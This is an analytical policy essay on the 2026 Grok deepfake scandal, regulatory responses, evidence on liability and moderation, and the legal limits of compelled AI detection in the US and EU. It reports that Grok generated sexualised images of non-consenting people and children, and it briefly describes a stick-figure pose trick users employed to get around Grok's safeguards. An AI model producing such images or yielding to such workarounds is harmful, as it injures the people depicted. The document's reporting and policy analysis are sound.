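| Authority | Action in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Both lifted their blocks within about a month |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Still open in October, with no provisional findings |
| California attorney general | Sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | Still investigating in April |
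| European Commission | Opened proceedings on 26 January | Undecided in early December |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Announced an inquiry on 17 February | Still investigating in April |
| Paris prosecutor | Raided X's offices in February | Musk ignored a summons in April |
| Dutch court | Ordered Grok in March to stop generating undressing images | Order issued |

According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people from illegal content and has set aside those on children's access to pornography. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond.

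The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks that Grok created. It has also required a special risk report on Grok and extended an older investigation of X's recommendation system (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). X will find its annual risk reports hard to defend, because Vergnolle found that none of the three mentioned Grok as a possible risk and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

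By April, women and girls whose pictures Grok had altered had also filed two proposed class actions against xAI in California, and the city of Baltimore had sued under its consumer protection code.

### Did the restrictions work?

Conger and colleagues reported that the number of sexualised pictures from Grok's public account dropped significantly after the paywall. They found that after 14 January the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still fulfilled requests for leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Many older pictures remained available. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

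Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot itself, using photographs of themselves and one another. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that they told Grok the subjects had not consented and, in many cases, were especially vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. With so few prompts, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be chance, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards had improved. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, which Grok might have refused.

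NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reports that the outlet searched X in April and found dozens of sexual deepfakes from the previous month. Many were of pop stars and actors, though none showed a naked woman or anyone who appeared to be a child. Users had found ways around the rules, such as uploading a woman's photograph with a drawing of a stick figure in a sexual pose and asking Grok to match the pose. In June, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised deepfakes on public Grok.com pages, some with full nudity, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

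These checks show that abuse continued, but not how much. The Internet Watch Foundation told NBC News that its analysts could not search behind Grok's paywall for criminal material. The paywall therefore made the remaining abuse harder for outsiders to find, even as it reduced the number of public pictures. Some users may simply have moved to the private app.

### What made X act?

Neither X's duties under the Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act nor the Commission's €120 million fine stopped it from launching the feature. The fine, for breaking transparency rules, came less than four weeks before the wave began, but it evidently did not make the company cautious about the rest of the law.

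Customers did not restrain X either. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures. The feature that produced them had caused worldwide outrage, but X's first restriction, two or three days later, was to limit it to paying subscribers.

X introduced the paywall before the bans in Asia and Ofcom's investigation, so publicity and official threats are the most likely causes of the paywall. The bans and the investigation may have contributed to the wider restriction of 14 January. California's letter and the Commission's formal proceedings came too late to have caused that restriction. The letter acknowledged the steps xAI had just taken, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026).

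Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* described the January restrictions as a rare win for regulators, who had forced xAI to act. This is plausible, but no regulator had used its power to fine. The effect of threats is also hard to separate from the effect of law, because an official's threat depends on the legal powers behind it. Unlike a newspaper, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block X.

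X's rules for Grok are more revealing because they differed between the public account and the private app. X restricted the public account everywhere, even in countries where the pictures were legal, probably more because of publicity than law. In the private app, where only the user sees the results, it promised to block pictures only where they were illegal. If X kept that promise, legal prohibitions had more effect on the app, where there was less publicity, than on the public account.

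The clearest effect of a legal duty was on a problem unrelated to the scandal that prompted Ofcom's investigation of X. Ofcom used its legal power to demand information and found that unverified accounts could sometimes get past the age checks on pornography. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. X also now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles complaints about suspected hate and terror content. The first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still doubted how effectively X took down illegal posts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

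Journalists got quick results too, but on a smaller scale. NBC News told xAI about its findings on a Monday in April, and most of the pictures were gone from X by the next day, though removing the examples in a news report is much easier than finding the rest.

Legal exposure also cannot explain why Grok behaved so differently from its competitors. Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly identical prompts, and all three refused every one, although their makers operate under the same American and British laws. Those companies may care more about business customers or their reputation, or have owners who don't want this kind of product. Musk had promoted Grok's sexual pictures himself. Voluntary restraint seems to work for companies that already want to avoid such abuse, so the case for legal penalties rests mainly on companies like xAI.

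#### The cost to the company

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and had to disclose its legal risks to investors before selling shares to the public. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that investigations of Grok's pictures could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reported that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images.

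That sum is about 0.03 per cent of the $1.75 trillion valuation at which SpaceX hoped to sell its shares. It may still be much more than competent detection would have cost. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. But the reserve also covers other litigation, and companies must disclose such risks whether or not they intend to reduce them. Nobody outside the group seems to know how much it now spends on detection. In April X claimed to monitor public use continuously, filter prompts and analyse attempts at evasion in real time.

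Apple and Google could have removed Grok and X from their app stores faster than any court could have acted. American lawmakers demanded in January that they do so, but neither company is known to have complied. Business partners can act quickly against a company, as Civitai's did, but nobody can force them to.

In July 2026, about seven months after imposing the €120 million fine, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is also trying to have the fine overturned and that the US government has joined its case. A company can therefore contest a penalty and still change the practice that led to it, perhaps because continuing would risk further penalties. But the violations concerned matters like misleading checkmarks,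 which are much easier to correct than an image generator that users keep trying to trick.

### If a separate company had made Grok

Ofcom, the Commission and the Irish regulator are all investigating X. If X had licensed Grok from an independent developer, X's duties as a platform would have been largely the same, but they would not have bound the developer. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a "related system" whose risks X had to assess. That reasoning could extend to a licensed model, but X would still have been the one obliged to assess the risks, and it would have had to press its supplier through their contract.

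The gap would have been larger for Grok's own app and website. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to a chatbot only if the Commission designates it, and it designated none until August. The British duties apply to services on which users can encounter one another's content, so they may not cover a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. In January, lawyers told Reuters that the EU AI Act did not address nude images of adults, though the nudification ban has since changed that.

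Other laws could apply directly to the developer. California addressed its letter to xAI and relied partly on a state law on deepfake pornography that had taken effect two weeks earlier. In the Netherlands, an advocacy group sued xAI. The company argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for the actions of malicious users, but the court still ordered it to stop Grok from generating images that undress people. An independent developer would have faced the same kind of claim, but only after the harm, and somebody would have had to bring a claim in each country.

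### What happened after Germany and the United States changed the law

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of liability by looking at a single scandal, because other things happened at the same time. Studies that compare moderation before and after a new law should provide better evidence, but few exist, and most of them measure something other than detection.

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018. Large social networks had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. Systematic failures could bring fines of up to €50 million. The law did not require networks to search for illegal posts, so it tests whether the threat of fines improves how they handle complaints. The Digital Services Act has since largely replaced it.

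The number of complaints each company reported under the law depended heavily on its own choices. In the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 items in complaints and YouTube about 215,000, but Facebook reported only 1,704. Facebook's form was hard to find, and the company left out complaints that users made through its ordinary reporting system. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined it €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting. The same office fined Telegram €5.125 million in 2022 for lacking reporting channels and a German legal agent, according to a source listed in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Both fines were for procedural failures, which are easier to prove than a systematic failure to remove illegal posts.

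The economists Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared tweets from Germany with tweets from Austria, which had no such law at the time, and found that German tweets on sensitive subjects became somewhat less hateful. Austria is a sensible comparison because it shares a language and much of its political debate with Germany. But if Twitter's German-speaking moderators became stricter in both countries, Austrian tweets would also have become less hateful, and the study would understate the law's effect.

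Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz also found that posts were less hateful after the law. They compared German towns with many and few far-right social media users, and estimated that anti-refugee crimes fell by about 1 per cent for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. The method assumes that crime in both kinds of town would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is uncertain because the politics of migration was changing quickly.

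These results suggest that the threat of fines can reduce visible abuse, but they don't show how. Platforms may have deleted more posts, or users may have become more careful once they knew about the law. Neither study measured whether companies spent more on finding illegal material that nobody had complained about.

FOSTA, the American exception for sex trafficking, is even harder to assess. Liability led Craigslist to close its personals section instead of searching it for traffickers. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the leading site for sex advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed the bill, so any fall in advertising that month could be due to the seizure, the law or both. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office found that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once, and that much of the market had moved to sites abroad, where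 police had more trouble obtaining evidence.

Pressure from business partners led the social network Parler to moderate more strictly without any new liability. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed its app and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler later returned with stricter rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group, and found statistically significant falls in toxicity, threats and insults. However, the study had 24.16 million posts from before the change and only 9.69 million from after it, and the most abusive users may have gone elsewhere. It also measured offensive language, much of which is legal. Parler's case is unusual too, because few platforms will ever lose their app stores and their host in the same week.

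### A comparison that could settle the question

X's policy of blocking some pictures only where they are illegal makes a better study possible. Adult volunteers could submit photographs of themselves to the same chatbots, with the same prompts, from several countries, before and after one of those countries introduced penalties. A scandal reported worldwide should affect the chatbots' responses in all the countries, while the new law should affect them mostly in the country that introduced it.

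Suppose the share of abusive requests that a chatbot refuses rises from 30 to 80 per cent in the country with the new law, and from 30 to 60 per cent elsewhere. The law would account for about 20 percentage points of the increase, and publicity or better technology for the other 30. To detect an effect of that size reliably, researchers would need roughly 160 prompts per group in each round, about three times as many as in Reuters' larger test. They would also have to test several companies, because a company that applied the strictest country's rule worldwide would appear not to have responded to the law.

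Refusing requests is only part of detection. To study the rest, researchers could immediately report every weakness they found to the company responsible, and also report a randomly chosen half to a regulator. If companies fixed that half faster, the most likely reason would be the threat of enforcement. A similar experiment with journalists could measure the effect of publicity.

Regulators could require companies to disclose information that outsiders cannot see, including how many people work on detection, what it costs and how much abuse they find before anyone complains. The figures would have to include the period before the penalties took effect. Ofcom and the Commission can already demand such information from X, and publishing it at the end of their Grok investigations would be a useful start.

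## When does required detection become state surveillance or censorship?

Even if penalties make companies search harder, people may object to the search itself. Supporters of a duty to detect regard it as ordinary product safety. They argue that a company whose image generator makes fake nudes of strangers should have to fit a working filter, just as a carmaker has to fit working brakes. The model already processes every request to answer it, so a check for abuse seems to take away little extra privacy. Opponents point out that users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent daydreams. They argue that a law requiring companies to search these conversations and call the police would let the state search thoughts that it could not search directly.

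After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the law professor Michael Geist told the technology news site BetaKit that Canadians would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. The comparison is only partly right, because Google delivers an email without writing the reply, whereas ChatGPT writes half of the conversation. OpenAI therefore has a reason to check what it is helping with, but that is a better argument for making it refuse dangerous requests than for making it inform the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also quotes Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, who wondered how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", a question American courts have dealt with for decades.

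### How a company becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to read someone's private messages. The amendment restricts only the government, so a repairman who finds illegal pictures on a laptop and hands them to the police has not violated it, even if he was snooping. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the police do not need a warrant to look at what he saw, but they generally need one to look further.

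The Fourth Amendment applies if the repairman was working for the police. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required private railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted them done and wanted to share the results. A company can therefore become the government's agent without a direct order, and an order makes this much more likely.

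A government search can still be lawful without a warrant. The Court upheld the railway tests because their purpose was safety and not ordinary police work. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed positive results to the police. The hospital wanted to get the women into treatment, but it used the threat of arrest to do so.

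If a search was unlawful, a judge may exclude the evidence it produced from trial, along with anything the police found from that evidence. In a CSAM case, the images may be most of the evidence.

American law has so far avoided this problem by leaving searches voluntary. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of child sexual exploitation argued that Yahoo and Facebook had searched his accounts as government agents. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the companies had their own business reasons for searching and federal law did not require the searches. The statement in section 2258A that services need not monitor their users appears to be a concession to the industry, and it also protects prosecutions by keeping searches voluntary.

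*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) concerned the next step, NCMEC's handling of a report. AOL's filter had matched one of four pictures attached to an email to a known illegal file. AOL forwarded the email unopened, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and viewed all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity because federal law gave it duties and powers that private bodies do not have, such as running the CyberTipline and knowingly receiving illegal pictures. He added that even if NCMEC were private, it had acted as the government's agent. *Jacobsen* did not excuse the search, because the analyst had examined more than AOL had.

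Walter Ackerman gained little from this ruling because the Tenth Circuit applied the good-faith exception to his case in 2020. The exception lets courts admit evidence from an unlawful search if the investigators reasonably believed the search was lawful. The Second Circuit also applied it in *United States v. Maher* (2024), even though it agreed with the Ninth Circuit's *Wilson* decision that police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. The exception can also cover officers who rely on a statute that a court later strikes down. A new law compelling companies to search might therefore put few convictions at risk at first, but the risk would increase after a court ruled against the law.

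### Would the same reasoning protect AI conversations?

The Fourth Amendment protects only what a person can reasonably expect to keep private, and courts have not settled whether that includes chatbot conversations. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they give to their bank. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit treated email differently because an email company carries messages much as the post office carries letters. The government could argue that chatbot users write to the company itself, which would make a company such as OpenAI more like the bank.

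Users could respond by citing *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone's location records even though the phone company held them. The Court was concerned about how much these records reveal about a person's life. Months of conversations with a chatbot can reveal more, so users probably have the better argument.

If they are right, a law ordering developers to search every conversation for planned violence and report the results to the police would be at serious risk of being struck down. The developer would be searching on the government's orders, without a warrant or any suspicion of most users, and the results would go to the police, as they did in Charleston. A law that only required the developer to refuse dangerous requests, or to show a suicidal user a helpline number, would be closer to the railway tests. Congress would therefore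 take much less legal risk by requiring either searching or reporting than by requiring both.

Supporters of compulsory searches have a good argument about known CSAM. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that having a dog sniff a car for drugs during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only something the driver has no right to possess. Comparing files with a list of confirmed illegal images is similar, provided the company sets a strict threshold for a match. This reasoning does not extend to a classifier for violent intentions, because most of the conversations it flags will be lawful and somebody has to read them to determine which are.

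*Ackerman* could also complicate Van Dort's proposal for a tipline with an expert panel on threats. If Congress gave the tipline powers like NCMEC's, courts could well treat the panel as part of the government. Except in an emergency, the panel might then need a warrant to read anything the developer's staff had not already read. The panel would need the whole conversation, so without a warrant, the staff would have to read all of it first.

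### The dispute over private messages in Europe

In Europe, the argument is more about how many innocent people detection affects than about who carries it out. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data, and any law that limits these rights must be necessary and proportionate. The ePrivacy Directive generally forbids companies to monitor messages without users' consent. It has covered messaging apps since December 2020, so companies that scan messages voluntarily have needed a temporary exemption.

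That exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026. A campaigner quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with later updates, said that in March the European Parliament rejected automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, did not agree on a replacement before the exemption lapsed.

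They did so in July. The Parliament had wanted judicial oversight, but Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal* reports that it came to accept that this would be hard to impose on voluntary scanning. The Parliament asked instead to exempt encrypted messages. At that stage, it needed an absolute majority of 360 votes to change the Council's text. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) describes the amendment as excluding "communications to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" would also exclude client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it.

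The member states adopted the new rules on 23 July, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The rules apply until 3 April 2028 and do not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. From February 2027, companies that use the exemption must publish their error rates and their numbers of matches and false positives, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026). Those figures should give both sides much better evidence on proportionality than they have now.

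The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, even encrypted ones. The Council dropped compulsory scanning from its position in November 2025 and now wants to make the voluntary system permanent. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable from 18 November. According to the cable, at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming (an adult approaching a child online for sexual purposes). Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images.

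The Parliament rejects a permanent right to scan everyone. It would accept compulsory scanning only of specific suspects and with prior approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this approval would have to come from a judge. The Parliament's position is nearly the reverse of the American one, in which voluntary searches are safe and compulsory ones are suspect. The German Bar Association agrees with the Parliament on voluntary scanning. Its president argued that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because companies choose to do it, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

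People have no more choice when a company volunteers to scan their messages than when the state orders it to, so the Bar Association has a strong point. Critics of the Council's position also think it would reward or penalise services according to whether they scan. If they are right, the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Skinner* would make an American court doubt that the scanning was voluntary.

Child-protection groups are more worried about delay. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of the year, that children's safety was at risk unless negotiators agreed quickly (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that civil-society groups had found on TikTok in support of broader scanning. But since outsiders could find the videos, most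 were presumably public, which makes them a better argument for searching public posts than private messages.

Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the draft law, but Reuter reports that Ireland has since proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. The Bar Association fears that this would permit client-side scanning. Ambassadors discussed the draft on 2 December, and the next talks are due on 8 December. If the negotiations fail, the temporary exemption will continue until 2028.

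Probably none of these rules cover a conversation between a person and a chatbot, because the exemption concerns services people use to communicate with one another. A chatbot conversation probably falls under general data protection law instead, which could leave it with less protection than a text message.

### What data protection law allows a company to look for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, address companies that voluntarily search for illegal content under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act.

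A company needs a legal basis to process personal data. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) considered "legitimate interests" the most suitable basis for a voluntary search. To rely on it, the company must have a legitimate aim, be unable to achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means, and show that users' rights do not outweigh it. The company should consider whether users would expect the search and whether any are children. The EDPB also warned in the draft that some detection tools have rather high error rates.

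The draft had also advised companies to avoid using personal data in such searches as far as possible. After a public consultation, the EDPB (2026) reported that the final version acknowledges that detecting illegal content often requires personal data. The EDPB also added a paragraph to clarify the legal basis. Companies that search voluntarily therefore have a firmer legal basis than before, but they still have to justify each method.

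Informing the police is harder to justify. In a 2023 judgment cited in the draft, the EU Court of Justice held that a private company such as Meta cannot, in principle, treat helping to prosecute crimes as its own legitimate interest. The company can share data when necessary to meet a legal obligation, and data protection law separately allows the use of data to protect someone's life. A developer that scans conversations voluntarily may therefore be able to close a fraudster's account in Europe but lack a clear legal basis for giving his name to the police. A precise duty to report would provide that basis. In the United States, however, a duty to search could make the evidence unusable.

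### Frontex, and notices from the state

Detection can also become censorship when the state itself searches for content and a company feels unable to refuse the state's requests. On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed giving Frontex, the EU's border agency, a larger online role. The proposal does not concern AI-enabled abuse, but it is a test of whether trusted flagging can remain independent expert work when a law-enforcement agency does it.

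Under the Commission's plan, Frontex would set up a centre to monitor public social media posts, report illegal ones to platforms and apply for trusted flagger status. The Commission argues that smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised border crossings. Jahangir reports that the Commission also says the plan respects the difference between a notice and an order, because platforms would still decide what to remove. Some public bodies are already trusted flaggers, including financial supervisors in four countries, but no EU agency or police body is.

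However, the centre could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove a post or hand over information about a user. Twenty-eight organisations, including the EFF, have asked the Commission to withdraw these plans. In *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026), the EFF predicts that platforms will treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders" and doubts that national authorities will examine an EU agency's requests independently.

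The plan is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own draft guidelines on trusted flaggers. Paragraph 31 recommends that authorities with the power to order removals "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". A separate department can qualify if it has enough autonomy and no power to issue orders. In the draft's example, a regulator rightly refuses a market surveillance authority's application because platforms could not tell in which capacity the authority was writing to them.

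The plan defeats the purpose of paragraph 31, because a platform that rejects a notice from Frontex would know that the same agency could next ask for an order and for the user's details. The Commission could reply that Frontex would only request orders and that national authorities would issue them, so the plan may comply with the paragraph's literal wording. Paragraph 31 is also part of a non-binding draft.

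In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court treated state pressure on a book distributor as unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor had formally withdrawn the books by choice. A Rhode Island commission had sent the distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and a police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done.

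A further problem is that Frontex would monitor disinformation and "hybrid" threats as well as smuggling. Trusted flagger status covers only illegal content, and a false claim about migration may be lawful. Frontex could send platforms ordinary notices about smugglers' advertisements without the status, as anyone can. The Commission needs to explain why priority treatment would achieve enough to justify the added pressure on platforms.

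### Which safeguards answer which objections

Limiting a search to narrow categories is the best protection against censorship. A company looking for "harmful" conversations has to form a view on people's politics, which a company looking for known CSAM has no reason to do. But a narrow search can still affect everybody, since matching known images means checking every picture users send. Categories also tend to grow, as the dispute over adding grooming to the European law illustrates. A legislature can slow that growth by writing the categories into the law, so that regulators cannot add to them, and by forbidding the police to use the results for lesser offences, as de Mello Barreto proposes.

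Human review addresses mistakes, but it does little for privacy and may even reduce it, because an employee now reads what only software had processed. Review also doesn't always count in Europe. According to the EDPB's draft, a decision remains automated if the reviewer relies heavily on the software's recommendation, as a reviewer with ten seconds for each flag probably will.

Notice and appeal work well when a company removes a post or closes an account, because it can restore either one, but they work badly for reports to the police. Immediate notice could let a suspect destroy evidence, and no appeal can undo an armed visit to an innocent person's home. The law could instead delay the notice. American wiretap law generally requires a judge to have the people named in an order informed within 90 days after the surveillance ends, unless there is good cause for delay. A similar rule could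 apply to users whom a developer reported, once the police have finished with the case. It would not help the much larger number of people whose conversations a reviewer read and dismissed, so companies should at least publish how many there are.

Separating the power to flag posts from the power to order their removal would answer most of the objection to Frontex. The agency could either report posts as an expert or request removal orders, but not both. Platforms would then be free to reject a weak notice, and a court could review any order. If every notice from a public body were published with personal details removed, outsiders could check how often platforms refuse them.

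Only a judge's prior approval for each target meets the objection to searching people whom nobody suspects. But requiring it loses much of the benefit of detection, because a judge needs grounds for suspicion and a search of everyone is meant to find people who have given none. When OpenAI's software first flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, there was no known request for a judge to consider. The Parliament's model suits investigations of people already under suspicion, but it would seldom reveal new suspects.

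Required detection is easier to defend when it stays inside a service that has to process the content anyway and usually results in a refusal. When a filter blocks a student's request for a fake nude image of a classmate, the state learns nothing about the student. Searching private messages between people is harder to justify. It is also harder to justify sending conversations to the police without a judge's approval to search them, unless someone is in danger.
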